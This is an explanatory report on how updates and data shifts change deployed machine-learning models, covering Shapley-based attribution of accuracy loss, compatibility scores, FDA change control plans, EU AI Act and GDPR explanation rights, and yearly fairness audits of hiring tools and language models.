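*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to divide an unchanged model's loss of accuracy among such changes. The analyst starts with a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The graph divides the data's distribution into factors, each describing how one variable depends on its direct causes. Any of these factors may have changed between the old period and the new one.

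The lactate example shows how the method works. A crude model predicts sepsis whenever a doctor has ordered a lactate test. The graph has a single arrow, from sepsis to the test, so it has two factors: how common sepsis is, and how often doctors order the test for patients with and without it. In the old period, 10 per cent of patients have sepsis, and doctors order the test for 80 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the others. In the new period, 20 per cent have sepsis, and a new policy has raised the testing rates to 90 per cent for patients with sepsis and 30 per cent for the others. The model's error rate rises from 11 to 26 per cent.

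| Model's error rate | Old testing habits | New testing habits |
|---|---|---|
| Old share with sepsis (10%) | 11% | 28% |
| New share with sepsis (20%) | 12% | 26% |

Zhang and colleagues define the *value* of a set of factors as the change in average error when only those factors have changed:

value = average error with only those factors changed − average error in the old data

Changing only the share of patients with sepsis raises the error rate by 1 percentage point, changing only testing habits raises it by 17, and changing both raises it by 15. Averaging over the two possible orders gives Shapley values of +15.5 points for testing habits and −0.5 for the share with sepsis. The increase in sepsis slightly reduced errors because, under the new habits, the model is wrong about 10 per cent of patients with sepsis and 30 per cent of the others. Someone who saw only that sepsis had doubled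 and errors had more than doubled might have blamed the increase in sepsis.

No hospital has had the new share of sepsis with the old testing habits, so the analyst has to estimate the error rate for that combination. Zhang and colleagues do this by *reweighting*, or counting some earlier patients more heavily and others less. Of 1,000 earlier patients, 100 had sepsis, and the model missed 20 of them. It raised 90 false alarms among the other 900. To match the new share of sepsis, the analyst counts each patient with sepsis twice and each of the others 0.89 times. The 20 missed cases then count as 40 and the 90 false alarms as 80, giving an error rate of 12 per cent.

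To calculate a patient's weight for any combination of changed factors, the analyst divides each factor's probability in the new data by its probability in the old data, then multiplies the results. If only testing habits change, a patient without sepsis who had the test gets a weight of 3, because 30 per cent of patients without sepsis now have the test, up from 10 per cent.

Real patient records have too many variables to count combinations this way, so Zhang and colleagues train classifiers to tell old records from new ones. With equal numbers of old and new records, a record that looks three times as likely to be new as old gets a weight of about 3. To isolate the change in testing habits, they divide this weight by the same ratio calculated from sepsis alone.

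### Why the method needs a causal graph

When sepsis becomes more common, doctors order more tests even if their habits stay the same. In the example, the increase in sepsis alone would raise the proportion of patients tested from 17 to 24 per cent. An analyst who treated the total number of tests as a separate factor would attribute part of the effect of sepsis to testing. Using the graph, the analyst would attribute to testing only changes in how doctors test similar patients.

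Accuracy figures cannot show which of two variables causes the other. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts one number from another. For instance, a model might predict the severity of an illness as half of some measurement. If the averages of both severity and the measurement rise from 2 to 4, the model's average squared error can rise by 3 points. The measurement may be a blood value that rises because patients are more severely ill, in which case the analyst should attribute the whole increase in error to the illness. But if the measurement is the dose of a poison, and patients are more severely ill because the dose has risen, the analyst should attribute the whole increase to the dose. Someone who understands the medicine has to decide which case applies.

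The method also assumes that the graph includes every relevant variable, that the factors can change independently, and that the old data contain every kind of patient found in the new data. The last assumption fails for the sepsis alerts of 2020, because no hospital had COVID-19 patients in its old records and reweighting those records can't add any. Leaving the COVID-19 diagnosis out of the graph doesn't help, because the graph would then omit a relevant variable. The method is better suited to gradual changes, such as an ageing population, than to a new disease.

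ShapShift, the method from the credit scoring example, avoids the graph by taking its groups from a decision tree, but it explains changes in a model's average prediction, not in its errors. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, which also avoids the graph, measures how intensive-care records change over time and tests whether these changes are associated with the performance of models that predict deaths. A hospital could use such an association as an early warning, but it doesn't divide the loss among causes.

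### Doctors after an update

Hospitals usually retrain a model once they know it has become less accurate. But an update can disrupt doctors' learned sense of when to trust the model, as Hatherley notes, citing experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2019).

Bansal and colleagues proposed the *compatibility score*, which is the proportion of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. It measures how much of what doctors have learned remains valid. In the following example, the old version is correct for 80 of 100 patients and the new version for 85.

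| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 72 divided by 80, or 0.9. The new version corrects 13 errors but makes eight new ones.

For a doctor who knows the old version well, these eight can outweigh the 13. Suppose she has learned which 20 patients it gets wrong and diagnoses them correctly herself. Together, she and the old version are right about all 100. If she still diagnoses those 20 herself after the update, the 13 corrections make no difference. She accepts the model's answer for the other 80, eight of which are now wrong. The update raises the model's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent but lowers the team's from 100 to 92 per cent.

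No real doctor knows a model's errors this well, so the actual loss would usually be smaller. It should also shrink as she learns the new version's weaknesses, and eventually she would have only 15 patients to correct instead of 20. Whether she reaches that point depends on how often the model changes. Hatherley distinguishes occasional updates from continuous ones, in which the system keeps learning from new data. With continuous updates, the doctor may never catch up.

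A manufacturer could instead choose an update that is right about 82 patients, including all of the original 80. This version is less accurate than the one that gets 85 right, but its compatibility score is 1, and the doctor could keep working as before without any new errors. The better choice depends on how dangerous the more accurate version's new errors are, but the score counts a missed case of sepsis the same as a false alarm.

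The score also doesn't show who the eight patients are. If all of them are on dialysis, the manufacturer can warn doctors not to rely on the new version for dialysis patients, but a warning is much harder to write if they have nothing obvious in common. To find out, someone has to run both versions on the same patients and examine the cases where the results differ. Even a list of the eight would not remove what Hatherley calls update opacity, because the doctor still could not say why the model had changed its answer.

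### Changes the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026, and manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation. A locked model can still lose accuracy as the patient population changes. A gradual decline is not a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events doesn't capture it.

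A manufacturer generally has to submit a new application before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a law of December 2022, it can avoid this by getting the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), published that August. It recommends the same three parts as the previous version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024):

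- a description of modifications, which lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and the reason for each
- a modification protocol, which describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results a new version must achieve
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

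Under the more detailed 2024 version, the plan should state whether people or software will make the changes and whether every hospital will get the same version of the device. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Otherwise, five updates that each lost 2 points of accuracy could all look acceptable, although the device would end up 10 points worse. A manufacturer that cannot resolve a test failure should record it and not release the change.

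Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from a different make of scanner, and adapting the device to a patient group for which the manufacturer previously had too little data. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not "blanket permission" for a device to learn by itself or for the manufacturer to replace the model without limits.

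The FDA's example of this boundary is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to produce fewer false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. If the retrained version meets both targets, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. But if the manufacturer discovers that the retrained version can also predict instability before it begins, it needs a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan did not mention it or specify how to test it.

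The current version of the guidance also includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may be selling an illegal device. The FDA can seize the device or ask a court to stop the sales.

### What users learn about an update

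The FDA's 2024 guidance recommends that a device's label state that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, it recommends that the label describe the change, the data behind it, the device's current performance and how users will be told about changes. These recommendations are not binding, but the law does require, more generally, that labels give adequate directions for use and not be misleading. It also allows the FDA to require a manufacturer to notify users if a device does not work as intended under its plan.

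An appendix lists further questions for manufacturers to consider, including whether users will see the version number alongside a result, whether users can decline an update, and whether the manufacturer can restore an earlier version. An auditor could use the version number to identify which model produced an old diagnosis.

Few AI devices have a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent. The second study covers only one year and appears to count devices differently, since the first averages about 265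 devices a year.

In the first study, 74 per cent of the plans described how the manufacturer would notify users. Most of these relied on changes to the label or instructions, 33 per cent used messages in the software and 30 per cent used direct correspondence. A doctor is more likely to notice a message on the screen than a revised label, so some users may not know that a device has changed.

### Whether advance approval explains a change

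A plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer foresaw when it applied. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* criticizes a proposal for similar plans in the EU on these grounds. A plan written in 2018 could not have listed COVID-19. It could have allowed retraining whenever the incoming data changed noticeably, but in April 2020 the manufacturer would still have needed data from enough COVID-19 patients with confirmed outcomes to train and test a new version.

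For the changes it does cover, a plan gives an auditor much of what was missing in Arkansas and Idaho. Before making a change, the manufacturer has written down the reason for it and the test it must pass, so the manufacturer cannot invent these afterwards. But like the update cards Hatherley discusses, these plans describe the model in general and don't explain why one patient's result changed.

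The Fibresolve update shows how much can be learned from a plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The original version uses only the scan, and the second version adds another image model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these are missing, the result comes from the original version alone.

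*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients, whose diagnoses doctors had already established. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer, Imvaria. The new version detected the disease in 44.6 per cent of the patients who had it, up from 41.0 per cent, and correctly ruled it out in 88.0 per cent of the others, up from 86.6 per cent. Neither improvement was statistically significant, but the plan required only evidence that neither figure had fallen by 10 percentage points or more and that both still met the original minimum standards.

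The two versions agreed on 96.7 per cent of patients and disagreed on ten. The percentages imply that the old version diagnosed 222 patients correctly and the new one 228. The update therefore corrected eight diagnoses and made two new errors, for a compatibility score of 0.99. This is good evidence that doctors used to the old version would have little to relearn. But the manufacturer had tested the original on the same patients, and a new group might give a different result.

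The comparison doesn't show why those ten results changed. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues conclude from the overall improvement that age, sex and lung capacity add information that the scan lacks. But the update also introduced a new image model, which could explain the improvement, as could chance. To separate the effects, they would have to test the new image model without the three extra inputs, then add the inputs in different combinations. The plan specified only the two versions needed to approve the update, and they say that isolating each input's contribution would require models outside its scope.

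Another part of FDA policy comes closer to requiring explanations, but only of single outputs. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, the agency's 2026 guidance on decision-support software emphasises that health professionals should be able to review for themselves the basis of recommendations from certain software that does not count as a medical device. A doctor who reviewed the basis of a current recommendation would not learn from it what the old version had recommended.

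One question in the appendix to the 2024 guidance on plans is whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model and tell patients and users about clinically meaningful differences. If Imvaria did this for a patient whose scan the old version had cleared, her doctor could learn that the new version flags the same scan for possible fibrosis. The doctor would then know that the update had caused the change, but might need a biopsy to tell which version was right.

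## The EU AI Act and the GDPR: logs, modifications and the right to an explanation

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets companies plan changes to a system in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices, but it covers many more kinds of decision. Its strictest rules are for *high-risk* systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are standalone systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it in its work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people rights over data about them since 2018, including a right to information about automated decisions.

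Most of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, so suppose a vendor launches a hiring tool in January 2028 and sells it to a retailer. The tool combines a test result and a rating of work experience, both out of 100, into a single score, using weights learned from past data. The retailer's recruiters normally interview people who score at least 60. An applicant with a test result of 50 and an experience rating of 78 gets an interview in March but no job. In April the vendor retrains the tool. She applies again in October with the same test result and rating, and a recruiter rejects her.

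| | Weight on test | Weight on experience | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5 | 0.5 | 64 |
| October | 0.75 | 0.25 | 57 |

### What the vendor and the retailer must keep

*Article 12*, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring, and to the deployer's monitoring. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. It doesn't expressly require a hiring tool's log to contain the applicant's data or the model version, although a decision would be hard to trace without them.

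A log with both could still be incomplete. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough when people and software decide together. It proposes also recording who exercised oversight and who made the final decision. If the applicant had also scored 57 in March but a recruiter had interviewed her anyway, the tool would not be the reason for the different outcome, and a log of scores alone would show no change.

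Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The log from March could be gone by October. The retailer also has a reason to delete it, because the GDPR does not allow companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. US lenders, by comparison, have to keep applications for 25 months. A European bank that uses a credit scoring system keeps its logs with the records that financial law requires, so it may have to keep them longer.

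Records about the system last longer than records about the applicant. Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation, including test reports and a description of relevant changes, available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. An inspector in 2030 could learn that the vendor had retrained the tool in April 2028 and how the vendor had tested the new version. But these articles do not expressly require anyone to keep a working copy of the old version, and without one nobody can rerun the applicant's case.

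### When an update needs a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The vendor of a hiring tool does this assessment itself. According to the July 2026 amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), biometric systems are the only stand-alone systems that may need an outside body to assess them.

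A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines it as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The April update may fall outside this definition because the vendor planned it, for example by writing in its documentation that it would retrain the tool every year on the same kind of data. Article 43 confirms that, for systems that continue to learn after release, changes the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. Even if the vendor did not plan the update, it may fall outside the definition because the tool still meets every requirement and serves the same purpose.

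US plans for medical devices work similarly, except that the FDA has to authorise them. The hiring vendor writes its own plan, assesses its own tool and is the first to judge whether a later change was substantial.

Schnurr (2026) considers several changes to a hiring tool in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE. Schnurr thinks the first change below is likely to be substantial. The others are less clear.

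| Change | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool for promotions, gives it attendance records and adds video analysis | Whether the original assessment anticipated any of this, which is unlikely |
| The retailer uses it for all jobs instead of only entry-level ones | How narrowly the vendor defined the tool's purpose |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Whether this was planned, and how results shift between demographic groups |
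| The retailer changes the weights or the cut-off in the vendor's settings | Whether the assessment covered the whole range of settings |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one | Whether the assessment anticipated a change that affects accuracy this much |

The answer matters to the retailer because, if it makes a substantial modification itself, it can become the provider of the modified system and take on the provider's duties. The vendor can choose how broadly to define the original assessment, which Schnurr calls a strategic choice. A broad assessment requires more work at the start but allows more updates later. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

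The legal test for a substantial modification concerns the system's compliance, not how many people's results change. Suppose the April update reverses the results of 100 of 1,000 applicants, moving 50 above the cut-off and 50 below it. The tool still selects the same number of people, and its measured accuracy may be unchanged, so the vendor could reasonably conclude that the update was not a substantial modification.

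### What monitoring adds

Once the tool is on the market, the vendor must keep checking that it meets the Act's requirements. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. A vendor that did this well would notice if the April update had made the tool less accurate or lowered the scores of older applicants.

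Where relevant, providers must also examine how their system interacts with other AI systems. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one system estimates the risk of an operation and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for alerts on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. Its estimates improve, but the second system was tested with the old estimates and may now perform worse, even though nobody has changed it. An auditor who compared versions of the alert system would find no difference and would have to trace the cause to the first system.

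As in lending, monitoring can't show how well the rejected applicants would have done. Article 72 also doesn't give the applicant access to the findings, so she has to rely on a different part of the Act.

### Article 86, phrase by phrase

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the right to an explanation to "any affected person subject to a decision". The rejected applicant can use it, but a journalist who noticed that the tool's results had shifted could not. The decision must have legal effects or affect the applicant to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Her view of the harm counts, but she can't decide alone whether the effect is significant enough.

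A favourable decision probably does not give someone the right to an explanation. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses that the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for an Austrian ministry, presumes that the article covers only negative legal effects, so someone whose loan application succeeds cannot demand an explanation. By the same reasoning, the applicant had no right to an explanation of her score in March, when she got an interview.

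She has to ask the retailer, as the deployer, not the vendor. The retailer may not know why the weights changed. Article 13 requires the vendor to describe in its instructions the changes it determined in advance, but the retailer would learn little about this update from a sentence about yearly retraining. When a mobile phone company buys a score from a credit agency, the agency is probably a deployer too, according to the manual, because the score prepares the final decision.

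Article 86 applies only if the retailer decided "on the basis of the output" of the tool. A person may have made the decision, as long as the output mattered. The Act's preamble refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, which is stricter. The tool must also be on the Annex III list, and the article excludes critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. A patient whose diagnosis changed because of an update to a medical device could not use Article 86 unless the device also had a use on that list.

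The applicant can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The retailer might reply that the tool gave her 57 points, that 60 was the normal minimum, that her test result counted against her most, and that the recruiter saw no reason to make an exception. This seems to cover everything the article mentions, but she would still not know that the March version of the tool would have given her 64 points.

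### Can the "main elements" include an earlier decision?

The wording of Article 86 counts against this, because it refers to a single decision, and the old weights played no part in the October decision. Article 86 also doesn't mention modifications. The Act deals with those in other articles, which impose duties on companies and give authorities the means to check them.

The purpose of the article supports a wider reading. According to the preamble, an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, including the right under Article 85 to complain to a supervisory authority about a breach of the Act. Failing to reassess a substantially modified system is a breach, and an applicant who doesn't know the system was modified can hardly complain about it. But this argument would also oblige the retailer to disclose anything that might reveal a breach by the vendor.

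The case for a comparison is much stronger when the decision is a change. Suppose a bank updates its model and cuts a customer's credit limit from €5,000 to €2,000. The decision is to reduce the limit, so the bank could hardly explain its main elements without saying what led to the reduction. The US appeals court reasoned similarly about Idaho's care budgets. Article 86 should therefore entitle the bank's customer to a comparison, but it probably doesn't entitle the job applicant to a comparison with March.

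### What the GDPR requires

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data. If a company has made an automated decision about them, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right generally applies to decisions that software makes alone, so it would not help the applicant if the recruiter had really considered her case. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers such mixed decisions, but applies only to the extent that no other EU law already provides the same right. It can be hard to tell whether a decision counts as automated. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily.

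In February 2025, the Court explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet refused to explain the assessment fully, citing trade secrets among other defences. The Court held that the customer had a genuine right to an explanation. According to BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), Dun & Bradstreet had to explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles" that had produced the result of the "actual" profiling.

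Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. If the GDPR applied to the hiring tool, the retailer could tell the applicant that she would have reached 60 points in October with a test result of 54 instead of 50. Like the advice about debt in the loan example, this would be correct but would not mention the new weights.

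The word "actual" matters when a system keeps changing. If the vendor updates the tool again in November and the applicant asks in December, the retailer has to explain the October version that rejected her, not the current one. It therefore needs a record of that version, regardless of what the AI Act requires it to log.

The GDPR may allow her to work out the change herself. Its right to an explanation isn't limited to unfavourable decisions, so if the tool had decided alone both times, she could ask about both. The retailer would tell her that a test result of 42 would still have got her an interview in March, but that she needed 54 in October. Since her data had not changed, she could conclude that the tool now required 12 more points from someone with her experience. This works only if the retailer still has the records from March and if a change in one input is enough to describe each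 decision.

### BEUC's position and the trade-secrecy reply

BEUC, an association of European consumer organisations, wants the Commission to interpret Article 86 of the AI Act in light of the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling on the GDPR. It points out that both laws use the word "meaningful", and argues that an explanation has to be detailed enough for people to recognise a possible breach of their rights. BEUC wants companies to disclose the system's purpose, the data they used and how these led to the result, without waiting for a request. It also wants a company that thinks it owes no explanation to have to give reasons within a short, fixed time. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond, but Article 86 contains no deadline.

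The shared wording is a reasonable argument, although the two rights are not identical. The GDPR's phrase "logic involved" more naturally means how a system works than the "main elements" of a decision. BEUC's list also omits whether the system has changed since an earlier decision, but its broader principle would sometimes require that information, for instance when the change may have been an unassessed substantial modification. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that the Commission and the EU's data protection board were preparing joint guidelines in June 2026 on how the two laws interact.

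Companies reply that explanations can expose their trade secrets, as the hiring tool shows. If the retailer tells the applicant that 4 more points on the test or 12 more for experience would have been enough, she can work out that a test point counts three times as much as an experience point. She would learn much less about a model with hundreds of inputs, but many applicants could pool the explanations they receive.

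The Court did not accept secrecy as a reason for refusing every request. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. EU countries may not replace this case-by-case weighing with a general rule in favour of secrecy. The procedure would suit explanations of changes well, because an authority could compare the two versions of the hiring tool in confidence and tell the applicant only that the new weights had caused her rejection. However, the authority would need access to both versions, and the ruling does not require companies to keep old ones.

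### When the rules apply

The 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for systems in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The amendment postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, so it does not delay Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 under the general rule in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

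| Provision | Formal start for stand-alone systems |
|---|---|
| Article 3 (definition of a substantial modification) | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 43 (new assessment after a substantial modification) | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 72 (monitoring by the provider) | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 (right to an explanation) | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 12, 19 and 26 (logs) | 2 December 2027 |

For now, though, the right seems to have no practical effect. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the proposed amendment, pointed out that Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Until it applies, no system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 has no systems to apply to. The final amendment also postpones Article 6. Someone refused a job in December 2026 could object that Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list,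 but the list itself depends on Article 6, so the Commission's reading is more convincing. She can still use the GDPR, which the delay doesn't affect.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Cooley notes that further copies of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

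If the vendor had launched the hiring tool in 2026, the applicant's right to an explanation in October 2028 would therefore depend on how much the April update changed the tool. A significant change in its design would bring it under the Act, but routine retraining would probably leave it exempt. In that case, she could not use Article 86, even though the new weights had caused her rejection.

### Permitted changes that users do not notice

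The retailer's recruiters may not notice the April update either. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that the AI Act is too coarse to prevent update opacity, because its test for modifications is designed to identify when a system needs a new assessment and doesn't establish when users need new information. Engineers record smaller changes, but they write those records for other engineers, so an update can be lawful and fully documented without users knowing about it.

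Their remedy starts with a *trustworthiness profile*, a list of the qualities a system needs to work properly, such as accuracy, robustness to new data and effective human oversight, with a way of measuring each. A rule then converts the measurements into a few levels. In their simplest example, accuracy is the only quality and the boundaries are 0.68 and 0.9, so a system that slips from 0.95 to 0.91 stays at the highest level. If it falls below 0.9, the provider has to respond, for example by restoring the old version or reassessing the new one.

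A second rule covers changes within a level. Here m(t₀) stands for the measurements when the system was first deployed, and m(tᵢ) for those after a later update:

disclose the update if the distance between m(t₀) and m(tᵢ) is greater than ε

The distance can be as simple as the sum of the differences between the measurements. The threshold ε must be small enough for users to get a warning before the system drops to a lower level.

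Their medical example is a system for emergency stroke care that uses brain scans and clinical data to recommend treating a patient on the spot, transferring them to a specialist centre or continuing to monitor them. After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images, and the provider retrains the system on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves slightly, so the system stays at the highest level. But it now recommends transfers more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and more borderline cases get a different recommendation than before.

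Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the update follows a recommendation to keep monitoring a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the update was permitted, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the system, but neither can show that the doctor knew the system had changed. Ferrario and Hatherley would put a short notice on the doctor's screen, warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. The doctor could open a summary of the differences, and auditors would get the full record.

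Whether the notice appears depends on what the profile measures. Suppose the threshold is 0.05, and the update raises accuracy from 0.91 to 0.92 and the share of these elderly patients recommended for transfer from 0.30 to 0.42. If the profile includes both figures, the distance is 0.13 and the doctor gets the notice. If it includes only accuracy, the distance is 0.01 and she doesn't. To include the transfer figure, someone has to suspect in advance that the update might affect elderly patients differently.

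The fixed starting point causes another problem. Suppose the next update returns the transfer share to 0.31 and leaves accuracy at 0.92. The system is now only 0.02 away from its original state, so the rule doesn't require a notice. But doctors who are used to the second version face a drop of 11 percentage points. The provider could avoid this by also comparing each update with the last version it told users about, much as the FDA recommends for medical devices.

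Providers have to judge where to set the threshold, because no formula determines it. Ferrario and Hatherley say that it depends on the setting, and that providers should justify and document their choices in the conformity assessment. The provider is responsible for treating any update below the threshold as unimportant, and reviewers can question that judgement later. If the threshold is too low, doctors would get too many notices, and if it is too high, the provider could avoid announcing awkward changes. The AI Act does not require a threshold of this kind, and the proposal has not been tested with users. A hospital could start by measuring how large a change has to be before doctors who don't know about it make more mistakes.

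## Fairness audits of language models that providers keep changing

The notices that Ferrario and Hatherley propose depend on a provider measuring its own system after each update. An employer that screens candidates with a language model often rents one hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Google, which may never check how an update affects that employer's candidates. An outsider can check with a *fairness audit*, which compares a system's results for different groups, such as men and women. But an audit describes the model on the day of the test, and the employer may rely on the audit for much longer.

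### New York City's yearly audit

New York City has relied on such audits since July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) allows an employer to screen candidates with certain automated tools only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

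The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from the city's rule, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, or 48 and 47 per cent, so the ratio for women is 0.98. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

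The law doesn't specify when an updated tool counts as a new one. Suppose an auditor tests a tool in January and the vendor retrains it in February. The employer could argue that the January audit covers the tool for a year, while a candidate could reply that nobody has audited the version used to reject her. The EU's AI Act at least requires providers to keep monitoring a high-risk system between assessments.

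Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked for every audit published under the law up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law applies to their tools, so the low number does not prove that they are breaking it. *Null Compliance* (2024) is named after this problem.

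The reports that do exist are poor evidence of how a tool has changed. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers and auditors had overwritten the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Some of the newer reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. Because the reports lacked version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a different ratio meant the tool had changed. Employers may also share an audit that pools several companies' data, so a report may contain little or no data from the employer that publishes it. A few audits used no real candidates, and at least one relied on scores from a random-number generator.

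In mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law. That December, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It now has a new commissioner, a larger budget and an interest in algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but the audits won't be comparable from year to year unless they identify the version tested.

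### The same questions a year later

Researchers have known since 2023 that a served model can change while its name stays the same. That year, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and again in June. They found large differences in how the same model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and computer code, and nobody had disclosed when or how the models had been updated. A later study, however, found that an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 had largely the same biases in 18 types of management decision.

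Neither study examined what such changes mean for an audit that someone already relies on. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) investigated this by repeating the same audit three times over 13 months. The prompt told a model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, described a start-up in a few sentences, and asked whether to invest and how many euros. The start-up sold an AI tool for learning languages. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed.

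Facchini used 36 names, three female and three male from each of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. Each founder had studied at an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Pairing every name with every university gives 216 founders. Each model assessed every founder 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model.

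| Round | Models | Start-ups per model | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

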